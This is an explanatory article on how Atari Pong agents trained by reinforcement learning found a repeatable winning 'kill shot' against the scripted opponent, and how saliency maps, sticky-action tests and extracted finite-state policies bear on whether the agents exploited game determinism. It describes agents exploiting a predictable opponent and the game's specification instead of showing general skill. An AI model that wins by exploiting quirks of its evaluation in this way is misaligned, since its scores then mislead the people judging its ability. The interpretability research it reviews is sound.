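# The Pong "kill shot": how Atari agents learned a repeatable winning shot, and what saliency maps showed about it

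## Atari Pong, its scripted opponent and how an agent learns to beat it

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, described a neural-network agent that learned to play Atari Pong from the screen image and beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time. It often won with a return the opponent could not reach, which they called a "kill shot". They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted, meaning it had adapted to one opponent in a predictable game and might do badly if either changed.

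### The game and its rewards

Pong is a two-player table-tennis game from 1972. Each player has a paddle that moves only up and down, and tries to send the ball past the other. Researchers mostly use the Atari 2600 version, which they run through the Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform that emulates the console and lets a program play. According to the *Pong* page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the platform, the learning program (the agent) controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left one. The agent receives a 210 by 160 pixel image and chooses among six joystick inputs, which in Pong amount to moving up, moving down or staying put.

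According to a University of Colorado lecture, the agent's reward is +1 when the ball goes past the opponent, −1 when the agent misses the ball and 0 at every other moment. The first side to reach 21 points wins (8bitmp3's *Tutorial Policy Gradients Deep RL with Pong from Scratch* also gives this rule), so a game's total reward runs from −21 to +21. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) lists an average of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human player.

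### Learning from the screen

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it sees into actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs a probability for each action. The network learns by reinforcement learning, without being told which action is right. It plays and collects rewards, and training then raises the probability of actions that preceded high total rewards and lowers the probability of actions that preceded low ones. At the start, its play looks nearly random.

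Greydanus and colleagues used a training method called A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), which combines an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which gives the probability of each action. The critic estimates how much future reward the agent can expect from the present situation if it keeps following its current policy. A single network served as both. It took in one frame at a time, converted to grey and shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels, and passed it through four convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, and then through a memory layer of 256 units. The agent needs memory because a single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. The last layer had seven outputs, six for the actor (one per action) and one for the critic.

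The critic matters because a reward in Pong arrives well after the stroke that earned it. The method calculates an action's advantage by adding up the rewards that followed, each multiplied by 0.99 for every step of delay, and subtracting the critic's estimate of that total. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.2 as the agent lines up a stroke, and the agent wins the point 60 steps later. The win counts for 0.99^60, or about 0.55, so the advantage is about 0.35 (leaving later points aside), and training makes the actions along the way more likely. If the critic's estimate had already been 0.55, the advantage would have been about zero and the win would not have reinforced those actions.

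Because rewards are multiplied by 0.99 for each step of delay, a point that takes 200 steps to win counts for only 0.13. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that this kind of discounting discourages agents from putting off scoring. Training therefore favours the quicker of two equally reliable ways to win a point, and nothing in the reward favours varied play or long rallies. A quick shot that works every time is close to the best strategy under this set-up.

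### The scripted opponent

The left paddle follows a simple rule, described by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. It moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The rule uses the ball's current height, not a prediction of where it will arrive. Delfosse and colleagues noticed that the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. They also let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every ten frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The correlation is so strong that some trained agents use the opponent's paddle as a cue instead of the ball.

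Nobody outside the rights holders can check the rule against the original program, since the source code is proprietary. Researchers rely on watching the paddle and inspecting the console's memory while the game runs. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote Pong and dozens of other Atari games by hand, aiming to reproduce the games' behaviour but not to copy them exactly. In the code of their project, JAXAtari, the ball advances by its velocity at each step, and its vertical velocity reverses at the top and bottom walls. A separate constant sets the size of the opponent's step, so the opponent has a speed limit, at least in this reconstruction.

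A limit on the opponent's paddle speed is enough to explain why a steep ball gets past. Suppose the ball moves u pixels sideways and v pixels up or down at each step, and the paddle can move at most s pixels. If v is no greater than s, the paddle can keep level with the ball; otherwise, it falls v − s pixels further behind at every step. The horizontal positions in the Pong instructions of *GAMEBoT* (2024), a benchmark in which language models play games, put the two paddles 120 pixels apart. The ball therefore takes 120/u steps to cross, leaving the opponent 120(v − s)/u pixels short when v exceeds s. A 16-pixel paddle that started level with the ball covers about 8 pixels either way, so it misses whenever v − s is more than about a fifteenth of u.

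This leaves out the effect of the walls. A ball that rebounds from the top wall comes back down towards the opponent's paddle, which was lagging below it, and gives the opponent a second chance. That fits Delfosse and colleagues' finding that the opponent still catches a steep ball unless it arrives close to the top or bottom of the field.

Such an opponent is not hard to beat. *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games Using the Same Perceptual Control* (2021) describes a hand-built controller that locates the ball and the paddle in the image and steers by feedback, without any training. It beat the scripted opponent by an average of 5 to 6 points across 500 games. When the controller could act on every frame, it won every game with the full 21 points, so its designers switched to a harder setting to get results worth recording. A high win rate in Pong is therefore weak evidence of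 general skill at the game. A learning agent still has to find a winning method by itself, which takes some luck at first.

### How a steep shot comes about, and how often by chance

The angle of a return depends on where the ball hits the paddle. The ball comes back flat and is easy for the opponent to catch if it hits the middle, but leaves at a steep angle if it hits near the top or bottom edge. *GAMEBoT* includes instructions to intercept the ball near the edge of the paddle to create a difficult angle for the opponent.

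In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Delfosse and colleagues estimate how long an agent acting at random needs to win a point this way. The paddle is 16 pixels high, but only the outer 3 pixels at each end give a steep shot, which makes 6 useful pixels. The vertical position can vary between 34 and 190, a range of 156 pixels. If the paddle's position is random, the chance that the ball meets a useful pixel is 6/156, or just under 4%. The opponent still returns about 22% of these shots, so 78% succeed:

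6/156 × 0.78 ≈ 0.03

Each attempt has a 3% chance of success, so the first success takes about 33 attempts on average (1/0.03). An attempt lasts about 60 steps from the start of the point to the reward, so winning a point takes roughly 2,000 steps (33 × 60). Delfosse and colleagues state about 2,200, slightly more than the product of their own figures, and a random agent they ran needed 2,230 steps on average.

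The agreement is good for such a rough model, though it may make the model look slightly more accurate than it is. A random player who loses by 20.7 points on average scores only 0.3 points per game, or about one in 70 of the points played, which is half the estimated rate. The −20.7 may come from different game settings, so the mismatch doesn't rule out the estimate, but the 3% is best read as an order of magnitude. When Delfosse and colleagues added a small reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, a beginner won a point about every 820 steps, 2.7 times as often as without the reward. This supports the proposed mechanism, since more contact with the ball means more accidental edge shots.

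Flat returns almost never score, so nearly all the +1 rewards an agent receives early in training follow a steep shot. Training then makes the actions that preceded the reward more likely. Greydanus and colleagues trained their agent for 40 million frames, which would include thousands of these lucky points even if the agent never improved. A successful Pong agent is therefore likely to rely on steep shots. How it manages to repeat one is harder to explain and depends partly on how predictable the game is.

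### Determinism and sticky actions

A game is deterministic if the same starting state and the same actions always give the same result. The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and Machado and colleagues explain that almost all games in the emulator are therefore deterministic and always begin in the same state. In Pong, a complete list of the agent's actions would thus fix the whole game, including every move of the scripted opponent, because the opponent responds only to the ball.

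In a deterministic game, an agent that has found a winning sequence of actions by chance can win again by replaying it, without using the screen. A policy that replays a fixed sequence is open-loop, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on the current screen. Either kind can win, so an agent's score alone is not enough to determine which kind it has learned.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an algorithm called the Brute. It records the sequences of actions it has tried and their results, repeats the best sequence so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 points in the game Asterix, about twice the 3,501 of DQN, a well-known neural network method that works from the screen.

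Sticky actions were proposed to expose agents that replay memorised action sequences. At each time step, the game has a fixed probability, normally 25%, of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. If a sequence contains ten changes of direction, the chance that all ten take effect on time is 0.75^10, or about 6%. In Pong, a paddle that stops a moment late may hit the ball outside the 3-pixel edge zone, producing a flat shot instead of a steep one, or miss it altogether. A closed-loop agent, which responds to what it observes, can correct the paddle's position if there is time, but an agent replaying a memorised sequence continues without adjusting.

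Under sticky actions, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's scores changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. Pong was not among the five games in that comparison, but Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO, another neural network method, on two versions of Pong. It averaged 20.9 points without sticky actions and 16.4 with them, though the versions differ in other ways that may explain part of the drop. PPO still beat the scripted opponent easily with sticky actions, which suggests that winning at Pong does not require a memorised sequence.

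Sticky actions disturb only the agent's own moves. The opponent still moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, and a steep ball still moves faster than it can follow. An agent can therefore exploit this fixed rule even when the game is no longer deterministic, as long as it watches the screen while it sets up the shot. Evidence that an agent exploits the opponent therefore doesn't establish that it exploits determinism.

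It is also unclear how deterministic the 2018 agent's game was. Farama Foundation's *Environments* page gives the sticky-action probability as 25% in v0 and v5 environments and zero in v4. The basic v0 and v4 versions also hold each action for a random two to four frames. In a notebook from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus (2017) ran the project's Breakout agent in Breakout-v0. If the Pong agent played in Pong-v0, its game had both kinds of randomness, and a purely memorised sequence would soon have gone wrong.

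## What the saliency maps showed

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps to find out how their agent won. These images highlight the parts of a frame that most change the network's output when altered. After studying the maps, they came to think their first idea about the kill shot was wrong.

### From a blurred frame to a saliency map

Each of the network's four convolutional layers has 32 filters and halves the height and width of its input, so the 80 by 80 frame becomes 32 grids of 5 by 5, or 800 numbers. These go into the memory layer, an LSTM (long short-term memory). From the LSTM's output, the network calculates the critic's estimate and one raw score per action, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

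They measured how much a spot on the screen matters in three steps:

1. Pick a point (i, j) in the current frame and blur the region around it. The altered frame is I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A, where I is the original frame, A is a copy with blur all over, and M is a mask. The mask is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 further away, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
2. Run the network again on the altered frame, leaving its memory of earlier frames as it was.
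3. Compare the new logits z′ with the original logits z. The saliency of the point is half the sum of the squared changes:

S(i, j) = ½ Σ (z − z′)²

The sum runs over all actions. The critic has only one output, its value estimate V, so its saliency is ½ (V − V′)².

Blurring around every pixel would take 6,400 runs of the network per frame. Greydanus and colleagues used every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes only 256 (16 × 16), and the mask is wide enough that no object is missed between the test points. They then enlarged the grid of scores to screen size and laid it over the game, with blue for the actor and red for the critic. The code in their Breakout notebook scales the two colours by different factors, so a bright red patch is not necessarily more important than a dull blue one.

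The saliency method blurs parts of the screen because blurring removes information without adding much. A grey square would hide the ball but also add a new object to the screen, which the network might react to. Blurring smears the ball's pixels over their surroundings, which leaves the network less certain where the ball is.

A small example shows how the score behaves. All the numbers in it are invented, and the agent has only three actions.

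| Invented case | Logits (up, stay, down) | Probabilities | Saliency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | – |
| Blur over the ball | 1.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 36%, 44%, 20% | 0.6 |
| Blur over the opponent's paddle | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 1.5 |

Blurring the ball changes the logits by 1.0, −0.2 and −0.4. The squares of these changes add up to 1.2, and half of that is the score, 0.6. The agent's most probable action changes from "up" to "stay". Blurring the opponent's paddle raises all three logits by 1, which gives a score of 1.5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A high score therefore means that the logits changed, which usually but not always means that the agent's behaviour would change. Greydanus and colleagues also tried using the probabilities, but the logits gave sharper maps.

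### The Pong agent before and after the shot

Greydanus and colleagues first watched the agent play without saliency maps. They thought it was luring the opponent's paddle towards the bottom of the screen and then aiming the ball at the top, where the opponent had trouble reaching it.

They then made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and noted what stood out. In a typical frame from before the shot, as the ball approached the agent, nearly all the saliency was on the agent's paddle, with very little even on the ball. In a frame from after the shot, all the saliency was around the ball.

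The researchers explained the first frame by the game's determinism. If the movements of the ball and the opponent are fully predictable, the agent hardly needs to check on them and can concentrate on placing its paddle to return the ball at a particular angle. In the second frame, they noted, the ball is out of the opponent's reach and neither paddle can affect the outcome, so only the ball matters. They concluded that the agent had learned to exploit the deterministic game with a precise series of actions that almost guarantees a point. They also took this as evidence that it had overfitted to this particular opponent.

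In a version for a 2017 workshop, Greydanus and colleagues wrote that the agent attends mostly to its own paddle "probably because" the ball and the opponent are deterministic. In the 2018 paper, they began the explanation with "This is because" and added the conclusion about overfitting to the opponent. Neither version describes an experiment on this agent that would justify the firmer wording. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) listed the Pong claims among those that nobody had followed up with an experiment.

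The saliency maps are weak evidence against the idea that the agent lures its opponent. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can draw it downwards by hitting the ball low, without looking at the paddle. Low saliency on the opponent's paddle is therefore compatible with both luring and a fixed sequence of actions. At most, it suggests that the agent doesn't check whether the opponent's paddle has moved down.

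### The agent's memory and the missing ball

The low saliency of the ball is more surprising, but the agent's memory makes it hard to interpret. The method blurs only the current frame. In xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a re-implementation that uses the original Breakout agent, the code feeds each blurred frame into the network together with the intact memory from the previous step.

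If the ball has moved in a straight line for 20 frames, the network's memory may already contain its position and velocity. Blurring the ball in the next frame then removes little that the network could not work out for itself, so the ball gets a low score even though its path determines where the paddle goes. The ball would also get a low score if the agent ignored it and replayed a memorised sequence. An open-loop policy and a closed-loop policy with a good memory can therefore produce the same map. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that the ball requires "minimal frame-wise attention", which is true in both cases. Concluding that the agent executes a precise series of actions requires other evidence.

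In a preliminary test of the LSTM's memory, the researchers reduced all its values by 1%, instead of blurring the frame, and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle.

This is consistent with the agent using its memory to track the ball, because the memory matters most at about the time when the visible ball seems to matter little. But an agent that replays a sequence would also need its memory, to keep its place. Greydanus and colleagues cautioned that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, in which case the result would not be evidence about memory in particular.

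How predictable the game was also matters, but the surviving code leaves this unclear. The Breakout notebook suggests the game was Pong-v0, but a later version of the A3C training code published by Greydanus (2017) gives results for Pong-v4, where the agent's average score after 40 million frames was 18.2. Both versions hold each action for a random two to four frames, but only Pong-v0 also has sticky actions.

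With random holds, the ball travels a different distance from one decision to the next. Over 15 decisions, the total number of frames has a standard deviation of about 3 (each decision adds a variance of 2/3, and √10 ≈ 3.2). An agent that stopped looking at the ball would gradually lose track of it, and the kill shot leaves little room for error because the ball must hit near the edge of the paddle. If the 2018 agent played in either version, its game was not "fully deterministic" to the agent, and the proposed reason for ignoring the ball is much weaker.

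### Maps from different stages of training

Greydanus and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every ten million frames during training and made saliency maps for these copies, using frames from the fully trained agent's games. In Breakout, the early maps were unfocused, but the critic's saliency later concentrated on the corner of the wall where the trained agent digs its tunnel. The Pong maps changed much less, and the 2018 paper mentions only a slight shift towards the ball.

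That shift is hard to reconcile with a trained agent that barely attends to the ball. The most likely explanation is that the selected frame shows the ball after the shot, since the 2017 version labels the Pong row "learning a kill shot". Either way, a slight change in one selected frame is poor evidence about how the agent learned the shot.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used averages to track this kind of change. They wrote their own versions of Pong, trained ten agents on each with A2C (a close relative of A3C), and added up the saliency on each object across a fixed set of 50 frames. Saliency was highest on the displayed scores at first, then on the ball, then on the opponent's paddle. It rose on the agent's own paddle only late in training. This rise coincided with better play, which agrees with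 Greydanus and colleagues' view that careful positioning of the paddle is part of a strong strategy.

The fully trained agents in the one-ball version still had most of their saliency on the ball. This suggests that low saliency on the ball is not typical of trained Pong agents, but it doesn't contradict the 2018 maps, because Beylier and colleagues used a different saliency method and a different game. They also compared four learning algorithms on Atari Pong and found clearly different saliency profiles even where the scores were similar. The maps of one A3C agent are therefore a narrow basis for conclusions about how agents win at Pong.

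### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues checked their method on agents whose source of information they already knew. They encoded the most probable action of a strong "expert" agent as a pattern of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. They then used supervised learning to train new agents to predict the expert's choices, which these agents could do well using the hint pixels alone. They trained a control group the same way but with random hint pixels, so those agents had to rely on the game itself.

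Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above the human baselines. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The difference was clear in the saliency maps for all three games (Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout), where the agents with useful hints responded strongly to the hint pixels.

This is good evidence that the method can find a cue that an agent uses. But *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the cue themselves.

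The hint pixels were also an easy cue to detect, because they have a fixed place on the screen and carry new information in every frame, so the agent can't rely on memory instead. The ball in Pong is much harder, because it moves predictably and the agent may remember where it is going. Determinism is harder still, because it has no place on the screen for a map to highlight. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent relied on determinism from the low saliency of other objects, and the hint-pixel experiment did not test that kind of inference.

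### The student survey

The second check tested whether the maps help non-experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of two Breakout agents, one that relied on hint pixels and one from the control group. The students watched the videos first without saliency maps and then with them, and answered the same questions each time.

The share of students who said the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% (11 of 31) before they saw the saliency maps to 58.1% (18 of 31) afterwards. The share who chose the hint-reading agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%, and the share who could not tell stayed at 16.1%. Several students wrote that they had changed their minds after seeing the hint-reading agent attend to "the green dots".

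The students also had to say what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. Without maps, 67.7% thought the hint-reading agent relied on the ball. With maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels. The maps were less helpful for the control agent, where the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the maps showing that the agent follows the paddle, the ball and the bricks all at once.

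The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Every student saw the videos with maps second, so some of the change may come from having a second look. Even then, 13 of the 31 did not pick the control agent. The survey used Breakout and a planted cue that is visible as soon as the map highlights it. The students did not judge the Pong agent, for which an observer has to work out why the ball is not highlighted.

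### Another Pong agent that scores with one hit

Other agents have found similar shots. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes a DQN agent that perfected a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the field. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) describes an A3C agent that needed only one hit per point. The first rally could vary, but every later rally was the same. The agent hit the ball high, bouncing it off the wall and down past the opponent, and then retreated to the lower right corner. It won all 100 test games 21–0.

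Weitkamp and colleagues concluded from this routine that the agent was mostly not reacting to the ball but waiting to use a strategy that worked. They compared it with an agent that had trained for only 500,000 frames and won by 14.99 points on average. This less experienced agent's saliency maps focused on the ball in several frames, and the agent moved up to match the ball's height.

The test conditions made repetition likely whatever the agents looked at. The game version, NoFrameskip-v4, has neither sticky actions nor random holds, and the agents always took their most probable action. The less experienced agent's scores had a variance of only 0.09, which means that more than 90% of its games ended with the same 15-point margin, yet it was apparently tracking the ball. An agent that repeats the same winning rally may therefore still be watching the ball each time.

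The maps came from Grad-CAM, which calculates how strongly each feature map in the last convolutional layer influences the score of the chosen action, then highlights the areas where the influential ones are active. It does this without altering the frame. To avoid favouring either agent, one of the three researchers played a game by hand, and both networks processed the frames from that game. Because the frames didn't come from the stronger agent's own rallies, the maps can't show what it responded to as it set up its winning shot.

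One of Weitkamp and colleagues' Pong maps resembles the 2018 finding in that it does not highlight the ball. But it highlights both paddles and, faintly, the whole field around the ball, whereas Greydanus and colleagues found little saliency beyond the agent's own paddle. Weitkamp and colleagues present the map as a failure case of their method because they found it ambiguous, though they thought it might still reflect some pattern the agent used.

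## Tests of the explanation: changed game states and extracted policies

Researchers can test an explanation drawn from saliency maps by changing the game and checking whether the agent responds as the explanation predicts. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen found that such tests were rare. They reviewed 90 papers, 11 of which used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims, and only three had further experimental support.

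Eight of the 46 claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, who had not tested any of them in this way. Four of those eight were about Pong, including the claim that the agent exploits determinism and has overfitted to its opponent.

One of the three tested claims resembles the Pong explanation. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from saliency maps that an agent had memorised its route through Ms. Pac-Man, so they added an extra pellet next to the route. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated the actions it had learned in training. A similar test in Pong would shift the ball slightly during a rally and check whether the paddle still moves to the same place.

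### Moving the tunnel and changing the score

Atrey and her co-authors ran their own tests on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. They used Toybox, a re-implementation of several Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. The altered frames therefore show situations that obey the game's rules, unlike a frame with a blurred patch.

In Breakout, the saliency maps highlighted the tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. Instead, it weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. Because the saliency depended on the tunnel's location, the map is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general, though it may still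 aim at them in the places where it usually digs.

The Amidar test is closer to the Pong question. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, possibly because the agent used the score to look up its next move in a deterministic game. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse, to varying degrees, usually because it died early. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern in every case, which shows that an agent's play can change greatly with little change in its saliency maps.

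From watching saliency videos, the researchers had the impression that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they came closer. In a third test, they found no substantial correlation between distance and saliency in 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency. Greydanus and colleagues also relied on watching videos for their Pong conclusions, so they could have made the same kind of mistake.

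None of these experiments used Pong, and the agents lacked the recurrent memory that the 2018 agent had in its LSTM. Atrey and her co-authors expected their method to work poorly for repeated changes when an agent has this kind of memory. Their results are good reason to doubt conclusions based only on saliency maps, but they are not evidence that the Pong explanation is false.

### Why the agent may use a ball with low saliency

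The saliency method blurs only the current frame, so the agent's memory may still tell it where the ball is. Between bounces, the ball's last two positions are enough to calculate the present one:

p(t) = 2p(t − 1) − p(t − 2)

If the ball was at height 50 and then 54, it is now at 58.

A second problem arises when two objects carry the same information. The opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, so an agent could work out the ball's height from either one. If it uses whichever is clearer, blurring only one of them changes little because the other is still visible. Both objects then get a low score, even though the agent needs one of them.

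If the agent gives equal weight to the two, the effect is smaller but still considerable. Removing the ball then changes the logits half as much as it would if the agent relied on the ball alone, and the saliency score falls to a quarter because it squares those changes.

Both problems follow from how the method works, but Greydanus and colleagues measured neither, so the size of each problem in the 2018 agent is unknown. One check would be to blur the ball and the opponent's paddle at the same time over several successive frames. If the agent's choices then changed a lot, it was using at least one of the two objects.

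### How reliable the blurring method is

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared the 2018 method with four others that also alter parts of the image. They used DQN agents on four Atari games, not including Pong.

In their first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A saliency map that reflects what the agent has learned should change considerably. The maps from the 2018 method changed relatively little when the output layer became random, even though that layer most directly influences the agent's actions. This was mainly because the saliency formula adds up changes over all actions. When the researchers counted only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. Using black circles instead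 of blur made little difference.

This result weakens claims about bright areas more than the claim about the ball. Blurring a bright area may change the outputs in general without affecting the agent's choice. But if an area's saliency is close to zero, blurring it changed none of the logits much, so it probably did not change the choice in that frame.

In the second test, the researchers hid the whole frame and then uncovered its pixels, starting with the most salient. If a map is good, the agent's output should recover quickly. No method was best in every setting. By their figures, the 2018 method did better than randomly generated maps in all eight comparisons that used black to hide the pixels, but in only three of the eight that used random noise. Many of the differences were small. The method identifies some of what agents use, but how well it does so depends on how the experimenter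 hides the pixels.

### A behavioural test with two balls

Beylier and colleagues partly answer these criticisms by checking their saliency results against what agents did. They added a second ball to their own version of Pong and trained agents with different rewards. In one setup the second ball was worth nothing, and in another the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it.

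They then tested 20 agents from each version in 100 trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some attention and sometimes went for it.

The same study includes evidence that low saliency on an object can mean the agent relies little on it. In Breakout, about 60% of trained DQN agents' saliency was on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before.

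These results are encouraging, but they don't settle what the 2018 agent did with the ball. The study's main saliency method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to the pixels of all four frames it receives. The agents had no other memory, so the method covered everything they had seen of the ball. The ball also started in a random direction, which the researchers intended to stop agents from memorising sequences. They warn that saliency alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, so they added behavioural tests.

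### A perfect Pong policy with three states

Greydanus and colleagues also claimed that the agent executes a precise series of actions. Three of the four researchers, Koul, Fern and Greydanus, soon developed a way to examine a policy's use of memory directly. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converted neural-network policies into finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states, each with an action attached, and the next observation determines which state follows.

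The conversion has five steps:

1. Train a network with a memory to play the game, then record its memory values and the features it extracts from the screen.
2. Train two small networks to compress these values into codes made up of −1, 0 and 1, and insert them into the original network.
3. Fine-tune the result to match the original policy. In Pong, the score was 21 for the original network, 20 after the insertion and 21 again after fine-tuning.
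4. Let the new network play, and list every state, observation and transition that occurs.
5. Merge states and observations that are equivalent.

Across four settings of the code lengths, the Pong machines had 373 to 383 states before merging and three or four afterwards. The smallest had ten observations and three states, one for each available action. A given observation always led to the same state, whatever the previous state. The current observation alone therefore determined the action, and Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needed no memory.

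This seems to contradict the idea of a memorised sequence, because an agent without memory can determine its place in a sequence only from the screen. The same study did find open-loop policies in Bowling and Freeway, where the final machines had only one observation and so could not respond to the screen.

### Winning without the screen

Three years later, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) reached almost the opposite conclusion about Pong in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They argued that merging states hides how a policy works because it groups together moments of the game that look quite different. They therefore kept the large machine and searched it for decision points, states where the next step depends on the observation.

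Their Pong agent scored the maximum of 21 and won each point with what they also called a "kill shot", although the shots were not all identical. They extracted two machines from the policy, using a different code length for each. One had 383 states and no decision points. The other had 384 states and two decision points according to the results table, though the text describes only one.

The decision point described in the text came up once in each point played and led to one of three loops. Danesh and colleagues compared two observations that led to different loops and found them almost identical. They differed mainly in the ball's position, because the ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds.

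To test whether the choice of branch mattered, the researchers removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and made the machine take the most common branch instead. They kept a removal only if the score did not drop. In Pong, they could remove all but one branch at each decision point. The remaining machine had 271 states, used no input from the screen and still scored 21. They also extracted two machines from a Pong agent trained with R2D2, another learning algorithm, and neither had any decision points.

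### How both conclusions can hold

In a deterministic game, the screen and the agent's memory can be two ways of identifying the same moment. An invented rally makes this clearer:

| Step | Screen | Memory state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | m1 | Up |
| 2 | B | m2 | Up |
| 3 | C | m3 | Stay |
| 4 | D | m4 | Down |

If every rally follows this course, a rule based only on the screen and a rule based only on the memory state both predict every action. Their predictions differ only if the game leaves its usual course. For example, if screen C appears while the memory is in state m2, the screen rule predicts "stay" and the memory rule predicts "up". A game without randomness may never produce this combination.

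The method used by Koul and colleagues allows the same ambiguity. One of their Pong machines had 380 states and 374 observations, which makes 142,120 possible combinations, but a nearly repetitive game probably produces only a few hundred of them. The merging algorithm they cite was designed for machines with missing entries, and it can fill in those entries in whatever way allows the most merging. The finding that Pong needs no memory may therefore hold only for the situations that occurred during play.

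The open-loop result has a similar weakness. If the game and the policy are both deterministic, replaying an agent's recorded actions produces the same score, even if the agent watched the ball the whole time. A successful replay therefore does not show that the original agent ignored the screen.

Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic game has open-loop solutions, but note that a network need not learn one. Their Pong result also goes beyond simple replay, since the original policy varied its routine between points and the pruned machine won with less variation. This supports the claim that a precise series of actions can almost guarantee a point, but it is weaker evidence about what the network responds to.

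Their tests on tasks with randomness suggest that how much the machines can be simplified depends heavily on the game. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. The machines for Atari games with added randomness did not reduce to a simple form either. The researchers suggested that either their method was inadequate or the agents had learned a large number of fixed patterns and chose the one closest to the current input.

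### Whether the results apply to the 2018 agent

Both finite-state papers used new agents. Like the 2018 agent, these were trained with A3C and saw the game as an 80 by 80 grey image. However, their memory layer was a GRU with 32 units instead of an LSTM with 256, and they chose among three actions instead of six. They also played a deterministic version of Pong in which each action lasted exactly four frames.

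The surviving code for the 2018 agent suggests that it played Pong-v0 or Pong-v4, which hold each action for two, three or four frames at random. The chance that 15 successive actions last exactly as long as they did in an earlier rally is 1 in 3^15, or about 1 in 14 million. A replay need not match exactly to win a point, but small differences in timing add up. The claim about a precise series of actions, originally made about the 2018 agent, therefore probably fits the later agents better, because they played without randomness.

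Results from the PPO agents trained by Delfosse and colleagues suggest that randomness makes the game harder. Their opponent won about 0.1 points per game without sticky actions and 4.6 with sticky actions, though the version with sticky actions also skipped five frames per action instead of four. In that version, agents that received the objects' positions instead of the image scored 17.2, close to the PPO agents' 16.4, so the difficulty is not specific to networks that work from pixels.

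Delfosse and colleagues trained separate agents for each version, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents without sticky actions had memorised a sequence. A more direct test would be to train an agent in the deterministic game and then turn on sticky actions without further training. If the agent had memorised the kill shot, the shot should then usually fail.

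## Altered opponents and the question of specification exploitation

Researchers have also tested what Pong agents rely on by changing the opponent. They did not test the 2018 agent, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

### Hiding the opponent

While building agents whose decisions people can read, Delfosse and colleagues discovered how much agents can depend on the opponent. Such an agent receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. It calculates relations between the objects, such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

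This works because the opponent follows the ball so closely. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle the steadier signal. A rough calculation shows how accurate it is. If the ball's height is spread evenly over 156 pixels, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels, and the 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the paddle leaves a typical error of about 4 pixels:

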